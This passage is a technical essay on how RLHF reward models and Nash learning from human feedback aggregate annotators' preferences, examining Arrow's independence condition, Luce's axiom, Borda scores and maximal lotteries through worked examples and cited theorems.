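In an extreme case, a reward model's score is one learned parameter times the response's length. Five annotators rank responses of 100, 200 and 300 words, and three of them prefer the 200-word response to the 100-word one. If all five rank the 300-word response first, training makes the parameter positive, so the 200-word response scores above the 100-word one. If all five rank it last, training makes the parameter negative, which reverses that order. The model's ranking of the two shorter responses therefore depends on how the annotators rank the longest one, even when their preferences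 between the shorter two stay the same.

Sharing parameters can also violate unanimity, which the unrestricted model satisfies. If all five annotators rank the responses medium, short, long, training still makes the parameter negative, because the two comparisons with the long response outweigh the one between medium and short. The short response then scores above the medium one, although every annotator prefers the medium one.

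No value of the model's parameter can put the medium response first. But Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the problem can occur even when the model could reproduce each annotator's ranking. They studied linear reward models, in which a response's reward is a weighted sum of its features. Training such a model with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with any of a wide range of other convex losses, can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second.

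The counterexample has two features and two groups of annotators. One group wants both features to be high, and the other cares only about the first feature and wants it to be low. The groups disagree about most pairs, and the best compromise is a reward that depends almost entirely on the first feature and increases with it. Suppose one response is nearly a copy of another, but slightly lower on the first feature and higher by twice as much on the second. Both groups prefer the near-copy, but the model gives it a lower reward than the original.

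Ge and colleagues also consider pairwise majority consistency, which requires a model to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can express it. Linear Bradley–Terry models fail this requirement, and so does the unrestricted model in the first profile, where the majority's ranking is B, R, G but R gets the highest reward. A linear model trained on majority labels can meet the requirement, but no linear method that uses only majority preferences can always satisfy unanimity. Ge and colleagues designed a method that meets both requirements. It fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the highest remaining candidate in Copeland order that the linear model can put there without violating unanimity.

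More flexible models don't necessarily avoid the problem. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) proved that polynomial rewards of any fixed degree can violate both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. They also found that neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two can violate unanimity, given suitable bounds on the parameters. They treat the voters as principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so a model could give a higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more harmful.

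Hollender and Kraiczy explain these failures by comparing the size of the parameters to a budget. Disagreements between voters penalize large reward differences, so training has a limited amount of reward difference to distribute. Most of it goes to the comparisons that are most common or have the largest feature differences, and the model may get a small, unanimous comparison wrong. They prove that, under further assumptions, a linear model respects unanimity if the feature differences in the data are all the same size and cover every direction equally. Even then, pairwise majority consistency can fail.

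In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (October 2026), Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy took another approach. They added a separate correction to each response's linear reward and calculated the smallest total correction that meets both requirements. The corrections can't be used to score new responses, so they also developed a method that reduces the violations the linear reward produces without corrections. On a real preference data set, this method produced 16% fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry model.

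The features also determine which responses the model can distinguish. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, by Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), splits a reward model's avoidable error into error from treating different responses as identical and error from preferences that no set of scores can fit. In the cycle of two-thirds majorities, a model that can't distinguish A from C has to give them equal rewards, although two-thirds of people prefer C. A model that can distinguish all three responses still can't fit the cycle. Richer features tend to reduce the first kind of error and increase the second. In experiments with preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

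Treating copies as identical does not solve the sampling problem by itself. If a model gives both copies of C the same features, the other responses are still compared with C twice as often, so B's score still rises relative to A's. Developers also have to remove the extra copy from the data or reduce its weight.

### Is Arrow's condition too strict?

Maskin defends the Borda rule by arguing that Arrow's condition is too strong. The condition is desirable partly because it stops a minor candidate from spoiling an election. In an example inspired by the 2016 US Republican primaries, 40% of voters rank Donald Trump first, 35% rank John Kasich first and 25% rank Marco Rubio first. 60% of voters prefer Kasich to Trump, but Trump wins if only first places count, because Rubio splits Kasich's support. Arrow's condition rules out such results, but it also prevents a group's choice from reflecting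 how strongly people feel.

Rankings contain some evidence about strength of preference. Suppose a person's utilities for three alternatives, A, B and C, are 10, 6 and 1, but an observer doesn't know which alternative has which utility. If the person ranks C between A and B, the gap between A and B must be 9. If C is above or below both of them, the gap is 5 or 4, respectively. Maskin proves that, on average, the gap between two alternatives is larger when a third is ranked between them, provided that the observer has no reason to distinguish the alternatives in advance.

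The reversal between R and B fits this argument, and Maskin uses an example with the same pattern. The two annotators who prefer R to B place G between R and B in the first profile, which suggests a strong preference, and last in the second, which suggests a weaker one. Maskin would not see a fault in R leading only in the first profile.

He therefore proposes a weaker condition. The group's ranking of two alternatives must stay the same if each voter ranks them in the same order as before, with the same number of alternatives between them. The Borda rule satisfies this condition because a voter who places n alternatives between A and B gives the one they prefer a lead of n + 1 wins. The condition still prevents Rubio from spoiling the election, because no voter in the example ranks him between Kasich and Trump.

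Maskin then proves that the Borda rule is the only continuous aggregation rule that meets this condition and five others. Four of the others require the rule to work for every profile, treat all people equally, treat all alternatives equally and respond to increased support. The fifth requires that if several separate groups produce the same strict ranking, its top alternative also comes first when the groups combine. In the idealised case, Bradley–Terry rewards rank responses by Borda score, so this theorem also supports the standard way of training reward models.

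But it does not justify the effect of the typo. The Borda rule treats the preference of the 40% who prefer B to A as twice as strong as that of the 60% who prefer A, because the 40% place B′ between B and A. The position of B′ is not evidence of a stronger preference, since a copy of B with a typo will always rank just below B. If someone's utilities for B and A are 10 and 1, the gap is 9 whether or not anyone adds a copy with a utility of 9.9. Maskin's inference fails here because the observer has a reason to distinguish the alternatives.

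His weaker condition permits the reversal because moving B′ from last place to between B and A changes the number of alternatives separating B from A. Enough copies can overcome any majority short of unanimity. Even if 90% of people prefer A to B, nine slightly worse copies of B are enough to put B first, with 9.1 wins to A's 9.

Sampling can also hide strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Low-income users need this information badly. Suppose they make up 20% of users, and the other 80% rank no responses between one that mentions the grants and one that doesn't. The response about the grants then gets the higher reward only if the low-income users rank at least four other responses between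 the two. Whether they do depends on which other responses the developers sampled, as well as how much the grants matter to these users.

Maskin could reply that groups often choose a rule before they know the alternatives. At that stage nobody can tell which alternatives will be similar, so the inference is right on average. Developers also choose a loss before they see the responses, but they control the sampling and can measure how similar the responses are before training. Ignoring that information is harder to defend in RLHF than in an election, where the organisers usually can't choose the candidates.

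A rule that uses the information must give up some of Maskin's requirements, because his theorem implies that any rule that ranks differently from the Borda rule breaks at least one of them. The weighted loss of Procaccia and colleagues gives less weight to responses that have near-copies, so it does not treat all alternatives equally. It also violates Maskin's weaker condition, because the strength it assigns to a preference between two responses depends on the weight of the responses ranked between them, not their number.

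## Can a rule satisfy one condition and break the other?

A rule can satisfy both conditions, either one alone, or neither, so neither implies the other. The two conditions conflict only when the rule must also respect unanimity and avoid a dictator, and even then the conflict depends on whether people are ever completely certain of a choice.

### One framework for both conditions

Both conditions can be applied to an aggregation rule that takes a profile and a menu and returns a probability for each alternative on the menu. The menu form of Arrow's condition relates the rule's results for one menu under two profiles, while Luce's axiom relates its results for two menus under one profile.

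The majority cycle from the first section is enough to show that a rule can satisfy one condition and break the other. Three people rank the responses R, B and G in the two profiles below. In the second profile, person 3 has moved G from the middle to last place.

| | The cycle | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | R, B, G | R, B, G |
| Person 2 | G, R, B | G, R, B |
| Person 3 | B, G, R | B, R, G |

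In both profiles, persons 1 and 2 prefer R to B, and person 3 prefers B to R. A rule that satisfies the menu form of Arrow's condition must therefore give R the same probability in both profiles when the menu is {R, B}.

### Four rules

The first rule fits Bradley–Terry rewards once, on all the comparisons among the three responses, and applies the softmax to any menu. It satisfies Luce's axiom because the rewards don't change with the menu. In the cycle, all three responses have the same Borda score and therefore the same reward, so R gets 50% from {R, B}. In the second profile, R wins four comparisons, B three and G two. The fitted rewards are 0.47 for R, 0 for B and −0.47 for G, which give R 61% from {R, B}. Person 3's new opinion of G changes the result between R and B, so the rule violates Arrow's condition.

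The second rule, random dictatorship, draws one person at random, with equal chances, and picks that person's favourite from the menu. The probabilities depend only on each person's favourite among the alternatives on offer, so the menu form of Arrow's condition holds, but Luce's axiom fails. In the cycle, two of the three people pick R from {R, B}, so the ratio of R's probability to B's is 2 to 1. When G is added, person 2 picks it instead of R, so each response has probability one third and the ratio becomes 1 to 1.

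A uniform draw, which gives every member of the menu the same chance, satisfies both conditions. It satisfies Arrow's because it ignores the preference profile, and Luce's because the ratio of any two options' chances is 1 in every menu that contains them. Its drawback is that it ignores even unanimous preferences.

The last rule uses a fair coin toss to choose between the first two. In the cycle, R's probability from {R, B} is the average of 1/2 and 2/3, or 7/12 (58%), so the ratio of R to B is 7 to 5. From the full menu, each response has probability 1/3, so the ratio is 1 to 1, which violates Luce's axiom. In the second profile, R's probability from {R, B} rises from 58% to 64%, which violates Arrow's condition. A biased coin would produce the same two violations, as long as both rules have some chance of being used.

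| Rule | R from {R, B}, cycle | R and B from all three, cycle | R from {R, B}, second profile | Luce's axiom | Menu form of Arrow's condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores fitted once, then softmax | 50% | 33% each | 61% | Satisfied | Violated |
| Random dictatorship | 67% | 33% each | 67% | Violated | Satisfied |
| Uniform draw | 50% | 33% each | 50% | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Coin toss between the first two | 58% | 33% each | 64% | Violated | Violated |

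### Training once or refitting

The first rule satisfies Luce's axiom because its scores come from one fit. Suppose the developers instead fit a new model for each menu, using only comparisons among the responses on it. In the cycle, R beats B by two votes to one, so the model fit to {R, B} gives R a probability of 67%. The model fit to all three responses gives each a probability of one third. The ratio of R's probability to B's is 2 on the first menu and 1 on the second, so this procedure violates Luce's axiom, although every model it produces is a softmax.

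It does satisfy the menu form of Arrow's condition. Opinions of G are not in the data when the menu is {R, B}, so they can't affect the result. Which condition a Bradley–Terry reward model satisfies therefore depends on how developers use it. If they train it once and apply it to many menus, it satisfies Luce's axiom and violates Arrow's condition. If they train it afresh for each menu, it violates Luce's axiom and satisfies Arrow's condition. The two ways of counting rank-order points in Arrow's election differ in the same way.

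Halpern and colleagues show the dependence in their notation by labelling each learned reward with the set of candidate responses it was learned from. A reward model that scores new responses after training is of the first kind. Gathering new comparisons and retraining whenever the language model changes is partway towards the second kind, since the old comparisons may stay in the data.

Refitting can also violate regularity. In the earlier typo example, 60% of people prefer response A to response B, so a model fitted to that pair gives B a 40% probability. After the developers add B′, a copy of B with a typo, and refit, the softmax gives B 51%, A 38% and B′ 11%. Adding a slightly worse copy of B has raised B's probability, much like the attraction effect in human choices. Random dictatorship can't do this, because a new alternative can only take people away from their previous favourites.

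### Why random dictatorship matters

As Brandl (2015) explains in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that when people's rankings have no ties, random dictatorships are the only lottery rules that meet two requirements: nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, and the rule never picks an alternative if there is another that everyone prefers. The only random dictatorship that treats everybody alike is the one that gives each person an equal chance of being the dictator.

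Language models produce many near-identical responses, so annotators may be indifferent between some of them. Random serial dictatorship, the best-known extension of random dictatorship to such ties, draws a random order of people. The first person narrows the menu to their favourites, the second narrows what is left, and so on. Someone who is indifferent between two paraphrases leaves the choice between them to the next person.

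Peleg and Pattanaik (1986), in *Distribution of Power under Stochastic Social Choice Rules*, proved a related theorem about rules that turn rankings and menus into probabilities. They required such a rule to satisfy regularity and a probabilistic version of Arrow's condition, and never to pick an alternative if everyone prefers another available one. They found that weighted random dictatorship, in which some people may be more likely to be drawn than others, almost completely describes how power is distributed under such a rule.

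They did not require Luce's axiom, and adding it would rule out nearly all of these rules. Suppose that people with a combined weight of w rank the responses R, B, G, and the rest rank them G, B, R. R gets probability w from {R, B}. From all three responses, R gets w, G gets 1 − w and B gets nothing. Under Luce's product form, R's probability from the full menu must equal the probability that the choice from that menu is R or B, times R's probability from {R, B}. All three probabilities are w, so w must equal w², which is true only when w is 0 or 1. If two people both have some weight, putting them on opposite sides gives a w strictly between 0 and 1 and violates the axiom, so only a rule that always follows the same person can satisfy it.

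### Pattanaik and Barrett's theorem

All the rules so far take rankings as inputs, and a ranking can't show that someone finds a choice difficult. Pattanaik and Barrett let each person have choice probabilities too. They were interested partly because lotteries might allow compromises that Arrow's framework excludes. For example, if two people prefer x and one prefers y, the group can give both options some chance of being chosen.

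Their theorem, introduced in the first section, lets each person have any choice probabilities that satisfy Luce's axiom and regularity, and requires the group's probabilities to satisfy both too. The rule must also meet the probabilistic form of Arrow's condition and respect unanimity. Unanimity here means that if everyone chooses x over y with probability at least t, so does the group. This implies that if everyone's probability is exactly t, the group's is too.

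The only rules that meet these requirements always copy one person's probabilities. This is stronger than Arrow's result, in which other people's preferences can affect the group's ranking when the dictator is indifferent. Here, if the dictator chooses R over B 70% of the time, so does the group, even if everyone else always chooses B.

Pattanaik and Barrett warn against confusing Arrow's condition with Luce's axiom. Their proof uses Arrow's condition to carry a result about a pair from one profile to another, and uses Luce's axiom and regularity to combine results about different pairs within one profile.

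The first step shows that the rule treats all pairs alike. In a profile where everyone always chooses B over G, the group does too, by unanimity, so by regularity it never chooses G from all three responses. The choice from all three is then the same as the choice from {R, B}. Removing B can't lower R's probability, so R does at least as well against G as against B. By the probabilistic form of Arrow's condition, the group's probabilities for R against B and R against G stay the same in profiles that differ only in people's opinions about B and G. Repeating the argument for other pairs shows that a single formula turns people's probabilities into the group's for every pair, and that the group's probability never falls when everyone's stays the same or rises.

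The next step is to find the dictator. A set of people is pivotal if the group is evenly split between R and B whenever each member of the set is evenly split and everyone outside it always chooses B. The set of all people is pivotal, by unanimity, and the empty set is not. Let h be a member of a pivotal set that is as small as possible, and consider this profile.

| | R against B | R against G | B against G |
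|---|---|---|---|
| Person h | Even | Always G | Even |
| Other members of the set | Even | Even | Always B |
| Everyone outside the set | Always B | Always G | Always B |
| The group | Even | G more than half the time | G at least half the time |

The group chooses R over B exactly half the time because the set is pivotal. Between R and G, nobody chooses R more than half the time, so neither does the group. It can't choose R exactly half the time either, because the set would then be pivotal even without h, and we assumed it was as small as possible. The group therefore chooses G over R more than half the time.

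The last entry follows from Luce's axiom and regularity. If the group chooses G over R at least half the time, and R over B at least half the time, it must also choose G over B at least half the time. h's indecision therefore stops the group from favoring B, even though everyone else always chooses B over G. The argument works for either option in any pair, so the group must choose each option exactly half the time whenever h does.

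A similar construction works for stronger preferences. Suppose h chooses R over G 70% of the time and everyone else always chooses G. Suppose also that h chooses R and B equally often, that the others always choose B over R, and that everyone, including h, chooses B over G 70% of the time. The group chooses R over B at least half the time, by the previous step, and B over G 70% of the time, by unanimity. It must then choose R over G at least 70% of the time, which is h's own rate. Pattanaik and Barrett extend this to every other percentage and then, using Luce's axiom and regularity, from pairs to larger menus.

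### Where the proof needs certainty

The proof depends on people who always choose one alternative over another. For example, the other members of the pivotal set are equally likely to choose R or B, and equally likely to choose R or G, but they always choose B over G. If their probabilities were all strictly between 0 and 1, Luce's product rule would require them to be equally likely to choose B or G.

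People who make some choices with certainty can appear in the theorem because Pattanaik and Barrett apply Luce's axiom only to menus in which no pairwise probability is 0. Regularity covers the other menus. A similar proof would not work if those choices were slightly less certain, because Luce's axiom would then apply. Together with the two even splits, it rules out any probability of choosing B over G that is close to 1 but below it.

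A stricter version of the axiom excludes these people, but the difficulty remains. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues apply the product form to every menu, including those with zero probabilities. They prove that the alternatives with some chance of being chosen are then the best ones on the menu according to some ranking, and that fixed weights determine the probabilities among any that tie. Nobody in their model could fill in the row for the other members of the pivotal set.

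But a person who always follows a strict ranking still satisfies their version. On profiles made up only of such people, the group has its own ranking, in which x is at least as good as y if the group ever chooses x over y. The probabilistic form of Arrow's condition ensures that this ranking satisfies his original condition, and unanimity ensures that it agrees with unanimous preferences. Arrow's theorem then implies that one person is a dictator on these profiles, meaning that the group always follows that person's choices.

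### Averaging log-odds

If every probability is strictly between 0 and 1, a simple rule meets all of Pattanaik and Barrett's other requirements without a dictator. The log-odds of A over B are the logarithm of the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B. For each pair, the rule sets the group's log-odds to the average of everyone's:

ln [P(A, {A, B}) / P(B, {A, B})] = average over people i of ln [Pᵢ(A, {A, B}) / Pᵢ(B, {A, B})].

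Under Luce's axiom, a person's log-odds of choosing A over B equal their reward for A minus their reward for B. Averaging these log-odds across people therefore gives the same choice probabilities as averaging each alternative's reward across people and then applying the softmax.

The group satisfies Luce's axiom, and therefore regularity, because it has one reward for each alternative. Its log-odds for a pair depend only on people's log-odds for that pair, which is the probabilistic form of Arrow's condition. If everyone chooses A over B at least 70% of the time, everyone's log-odds are at least ln(7/3), so their average is too, and the group meets the unanimity requirement. Everyone has the same influence, so nobody is a dictator. Unequal weights would also work, provided they are positive and add to 1.

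The menu form of Arrow's condition holds as well. When all probabilities are strictly positive, Luce's axiom makes the pairwise ratios determine the probabilities on every larger menu. So if preferences over outside alternatives don't affect the probabilities on pairs, they don't affect them on larger menus either. In Arrow's framework, a single group ordering likewise extends the condition from pairs to larger menus.

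Statisticians use the same formula to combine experts' opinions. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) describes log-linear pooling, which raises each expert's probabilities to a power and multiplies the results across experts. If a hypothesis is ruled out and the experts rescale their remaining probabilities to add up to 1, the ratios among the pooled probabilities stay the same. The pooled probabilities therefore satisfy Luce's axiom, with hypotheses in place of responses.

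### What the average compares

This result is consistent with Arrow's theorem, because the probabilistic form of his condition lets the rule use more information than a ranking contains. Suppose each person in the cycle gives their first choice a value of 4, their second 2 and their third 1. The odds of R over B are 2 to 1 for persons 1 and 2, and 1 to 4 for person 3. The product of these odds is 1, so the log-odds average to zero and the group is equally likely to choose R or B.

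In the second profile, person 3 moves G to last place, and R's value for that person rises from 1 to 2. Person 3 still prefers B to R, but now by a ratio of only 2 to 1. The group now chooses R over B 56% of the time. Everyone ranks R and B as before, so the rule violates Arrow's original condition. It satisfies the probabilistic form because person 3's probability of choosing R over B has changed.

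Averaging log-odds assumes that a one-unit difference means the same thing for everyone. The rule therefore needs to compare the strength of different people's preferences, which Arrow avoided by using only rankings.

One possible defence is that choices reveal a common unit. In *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) develop the economist Francis Edgeworth's 1881 suggestion to measure utility in just noticeable differences. A difference that one person can barely detect counts as equal to a difference that another person can barely detect. Argenziano and Gilboa argue that choice data are then enough to justify adding utilities across people. Log-odds rest on a similar idea, since they treat two differences as equal if people detect them equally reliably.

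An annotator's reliability does not measure how important the choice is to them. An annotator who picks A over B 95% of the time has log-odds of 2.94, and one who picks A 60% of the time has log-odds of 0.41, so the first has about seven times the effect. The second may be tired or careless, or may care a great deal about the choice but find it hard to judge, as when a patient compares two explanations of a treatment.

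A person who is nearly certain can also come close to dictating the result. If nine people choose A over B 30% of the time and a tenth person chooses it 99.99% of the time, the group chooses A 54% of the time. The rule fails when people are completely certain. One person who always chooses A has infinite log-odds and overrides everyone who is not certain, and two people who are certain of opposite choices leave the average undefined. The rule therefore can't serve as a counterexample to Pattanaik and Barrett's theorem, which also covers people who are completely certain.

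The log-odds would be difficult to estimate. An annotator who chooses A ten times out of ten seems to have infinite log-odds, and so does one who answers only once. Developers would need either many answers from each annotator or a separate reward model for each annotator that limits how extreme the rewards can be. They would also have to record who gave which answer.

### What pooled data average instead

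Pooling standard RLHF data averages the annotators' probabilities, not their log-odds. Dong and colleagues define the pooled probability for a pair as the average of the annotators' Bradley–Terry probabilities, and Procaccia and colleagues use the same kind of average for annotators drawn at random. Suppose one annotator chooses A over B 99% of the time and another chooses it 40% of the time. If both give the same number of answers, A wins 69.5% of the comparisons. Averaging log-odds would give 89%, because log-odds give more weight to probabilities near 0% or 100%.

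The two averages can disagree about which response is better.

| | Probability of choosing A over B |
|---|---|
| First annotator | 99% |
| Second annotator | 20% |
| Third annotator | 20% |
| Average of probabilities | 46% |
| From the average of log-odds | 65% |

Averaging probabilities limits how much one person can affect the result. However certain the first annotator becomes, A's share can't rise above 47%. Averaging also avoids the problem with infinite log-odds, so developers can use a single answer from each annotator.

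Random dictatorship produces an average of people's choice probabilities if the person drawn may choose randomly. Each comparison in the data records the answer of one annotator drawn from the pool, so the data are in effect a sample of random dictatorship on pairs. The shares choosing each option satisfy the probabilistic form of Arrow's condition, because the share for a pair depends only on people's probabilities for that pair. They also respect unanimity. But they need not satisfy Luce's axiom, since a mixture of people who each obey it can violate it.

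Dong and colleagues measure violations of Luce's product rule by adding up the log-odds around a circle of three responses. The sum is zero when the rule holds, so it is zero for every person who satisfies Luce's axiom with positive probabilities. Averaging these people's log-odds keeps the sum at zero, but averaging their probabilities usually does not.

In the cycle with values of 4, 2 and 1, the three people's odds on each pair are 2 to 1, 2 to 1 and 1 to 4, so the average probability is (2/3 + 2/3 + 1/5) / 3, or 51%. The pooled data therefore contain a slight majority cycle, and the log-odds around it sum to 0.13. No single set of values fits the pooled data, even though each person's choices fit some set exactly. If the three people always followed their rankings, the majority share on each pair would be two-thirds and the sum would be 2.08.

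Fitting one Bradley–Terry model to the pooled data forces the sum back to zero, and the fitted scores satisfy Luce's axiom on every menu. To achieve this, the fit adjusts its prediction for each pair in light of the others, so opinions of G affect the prediction for R and B. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooling does not recover a neutral human preference. The resulting score reflects an aggregation rule that depends on the sampling, the model of annotators' answers and the loss. With log-odds averaging, the developers would instead fit each person separately and then combine the rewards. A person's opinion of G would then affect the prediction for R and B only if it also changed that person's odds between R and B.

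## Do methods without a reward model satisfy either condition?

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains a language model on pairwise preferences without first fitting a reward model. It aims for a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin. Maximal lotteries violate Luce's axiom whenever majority preferences form a cycle. They are closely related to a version of Arrow's condition that applies to the group's preferences between lotteries, not to the probability of each response.

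Direct preference optimization also skips the separate reward model. But its loss uses the Bradley–Terry formula, so in the idealised case it favours responses with high Borda scores, as ordinary RLHF does.

### A game on majority margins

The majority margin of R over B is the share of people who prefer R to B minus the share who prefer B to R. If 60% prefer R and 40% prefer B, the margin is 0.2. In a zero-sum game based on these margins, two players each name a response, possibly at random, and the player whose response loses the majority vote pays the other the margin. A maximal lottery is a way of choosing that never loses on average, whatever the opponent does. If both players use one, neither can gain by switching, so the game is in equilibrium.

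John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that at least one such lottery exists. Brandl and Brandt note in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) that there is exactly one if the number of voters is odd and no voter is indifferent between any two alternatives.

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response by majority vote. If there is one, the maximal lottery always picks it. In a three-way cycle, the lottery gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. In the three-voter cycle from the previous section, R beats B, B beats G and G beats R, each by two votes to one. The margins are equal, so each response gets a probability of one third.

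### Training towards the equilibrium

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, a network that takes two responses as input and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The preference model can represent cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A), which no set of rewards can represent.

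Munos and colleagues then look for the language model with the highest win rate against its strongest possible opponent. A win rate is one half plus half the expected margin, so this is the same game. Halpern and colleagues confirm that the solution is a maximal lottery when there is one prompt, a finite list of responses and no penalty for moving away from the original model.

At each training step, the current model writes one response and an opponent writes another. The first response's reward is the probability that people prefer it to the second. In one version, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the original one, and in another, it approximates an average of the model's past versions. The same response can earn a different reward later in training because the opponent has changed.

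In practice, developers usually keep the penalty. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, a 2026 paper, identifies the resulting target as a quantal response equilibrium, in which stronger responses are more likely but weaker ones still appear. The formula is the same as for RLHF, except that each response's win rate against the trained model replaces its reward. Suppose the penalty strength β is 0.1 and the original model gives R and B equally often. If two-thirds of people prefer R to B, the trained model gives R 84% of the time, whereas the maximal lottery would always give R.

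### The colour experiment

Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared RLHF with a lottery-based method on a prompt for the model's favourite colour. They started from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. They generated 2,048 comparisons for each data set. For each comparison, they drew two colours and one simulated person, and recorded which colour that person preferred.

The researchers trained one copy of the model with standard RLHF and another with Self-Play Preference Optimization, a method related to NLHF. Self-Play Preference Optimization rewards a response by its average win rate against other responses sampled from the same model. They took the win rates directly from the data instead of training a preference model, and they set the penalty to zero for both methods.

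| Simulated people | Colours on the menu | RLHF mostly gives | Lottery-based method mostly gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rank R, B; three rank B, R | R, B | B | B |
| Two rank R, G, B; three rank B, R, G | R, G, B | R | B |
| The three-voter cycle | R, G, B | One colour, G in this run | Each colour about a third of the time |

RLHF moved from B to R when the researchers added G, because R then had a higher Borda score than B. The lottery-based method stayed at B, which three out of five people prefer to either of the other colours.

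Maura-Rivero and colleagues present the first two rows as a test of IIA. Their definition compares two profiles and requires the choice between a and b to stay the same if people change only their opinions of other alternatives. But the experiment compares two menus, and everyone's opinions stay the same. RLHF chose R from three colours and B from two, which violates contraction consistency. Arrow mixes up the same two comparisons in his story of the dead candidate.

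The researchers also trained a new reward model for each menu. As the previous section explained, this satisfies the menu form of Arrow's condition, so these two runs could not have revealed a violation of it.

Their conclusion that RLHF violates Arrow's condition is still correct, as shown by the earlier example in which two annotators move G to last place. A direct test would be to train both methods on the profiles before and after this change. Based on the Borda scores, RLHF should switch from R to B, while the lottery-based method should stay at B, the Condorcet winner in both profiles. That result would not show that the lottery-based method always satisfies the condition, because neither profile contains a cycle.

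### What satisfies Arrow's condition

Maura-Rivero and colleagues base the general claim on a theorem from Brandl and Brandt's *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017). Brandl and Brandt drop Arrow's requirement that the group's preferences form a ranking, and they let people and groups have preferences between lotteries as well as between single alternatives.

Their version of Arrow's condition requires that, for any set of alternatives such as R and B, the group's preferences among lotteries over that set depend only on people's preferences among the same lotteries. The rule must also respect unanimous preferences and treat everyone alike. With at least five alternatives and a sufficiently wide range of possible preferences, only one rule meets these requirements. It compares two lotteries by drawing a response from each and picking a person at random. The group prefers the first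 lottery if that person is more likely to prefer the first lottery's response than to prefer the second's.

This amounts to comparing lotteries by expected majority margin, so the group's most preferred lotteries are the maximal ones. But Arrow's condition holds here for the group's preferences between lotteries. Opinions of G don't affect how the group compares any two lotteries over R and B, including R for certain and B for certain.

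That preference need not be transitive. In the cycle, the group prefers R to B, B to G and G to R. A best lottery still exists, because a lottery that gives each response a probability of one third ties with every other lottery. But finding the best lottery requires all three margins, so the theorem does not prevent people's opinions of G from changing how that lottery divides its probability between R and B.

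The theorem also depends on a strong assumption about people. Brandl and Brandt prove that, with at least four alternatives, their requirements can be met only if each person prefers whichever lottery is more likely to produce the better response, regardless of how much better that response is. Someone whose utilities for R, B and G are 10, 9 and 0 would have to prefer a 60% chance of R and a 40% chance of G to getting B for certain, although the lottery's average utility is 6 and B's utility is 9.

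Even one person with an ordinary ranking can then have cyclic preferences between lotteries. Take someone who ranks four responses A, B, C, D:

- C for certain beats a lottery with 40% A and 60% D, because it gives the better response 60% of the time.
- That lottery beats one with 60% B and 40% D, by 40% to 36%, with ties the rest of the time.
- The lottery with B and D beats C for certain, again 60% of the time.

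Brandl and Brandt reply that a chooser needs a best option, which their assumptions guarantee, rather than a complete ranking. They also cite experiments in which people's choices between lotteries followed this pattern.

A stricter version of Arrow's condition fails even for the group's preferences. It requires the group's comparison of any two lotteries to depend only on which of the two each person prefers. Suppose one lottery gives R for certain, and the other gives B with probability two-thirds and G with probability one-third. If one person ranks R first and another ranks B, R, G, the first prefers R, the second prefers the B-G lottery, and the group prefers R. If the first person instead ranks G, R, B and the second ranks R last, each still prefers the same lottery as before, but the group now prefers the B-G lottery.

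### How a cycle changes the probabilities

The two profiles from the previous section, in which person 3 moves G from the middle to last place, show what happens to the probability of each response.

| | Maximal lottery from {R, B} | Maximal lottery from {R, B, G} |
|---|---|---|
| The cycle | R 100% | R, B and G 33% each |
| Second profile | R 100% | R 100% |

In the cycle, two of the three people prefer R to B, so the lottery from {R, B} always picks R. Adding G lowers R's probability to one third. The product form of Luce's axiom requires R to get all of the two-thirds probability that the choice is R or B, but B gets half of it.

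B's probability has risen from zero to one third, which also violates regularity. B gains because it beats G, which beats R. The penalty in NLHF reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. With β at 0.1 and an original model that gives all available responses equally often, adding G raises B's probability from 16% to 33%.

When all three responses are available, Person 3's new opinion of G makes R the Condorcet winner. The lottery therefore moves from an even split between R and B in the first profile to R alone in the second, even though nobody has changed their mind about R and B. Maximal lotteries therefore fail the definition that Maura-Rivero and colleagues give, if we apply it to probabilities.

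They do satisfy the menu form of Arrow's condition. That form allows opinions of G to matter here because G is on the menu. When only R and B are available, the lottery is the same in both profiles. The menu form is easy to satisfy. Any rule that uses only the margins between available responses satisfies it, and *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) calls it "no more than a framework requirement" for rules that take both a profile and a menu.

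Contraction consistency also holds, but only for whole lotteries. In an example from Brandl and Brandt, 100 delegates rank four budget proposals, and the maximal lottery assigns probability 1/6 each to A and B, 2/3 to C, and 0 to D. That lottery remains the best if D is withdrawn. But in the cycle, removing G makes the original lottery unavailable, so contraction consistency does not restrict what replaces it.

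All these failures require a cycle or a tie in the majority preferences. Without either, the maximal lottery picks the available response that a majority prefers to each of the others. Its choices then satisfy regularity and the product form of Luce's axiom, and opinions of G cannot affect whether R or B ranks higher.

Cycles seem to be uncommon in political elections. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, cite evidence that most elections have a Condorcet winner, but also simulations with 15 voters in which the chance of having one fell from 98% with three alternatives to 59% with 50. A language model has far more than 50 possible responses. Maura-Rivero and colleagues accept that a single text is unlikely to beat all others, but argue that it would be enough for the model to stay within the Smith set, the smallest set of responses in which every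 member beats every response outside it.

### Exact and approximate copies

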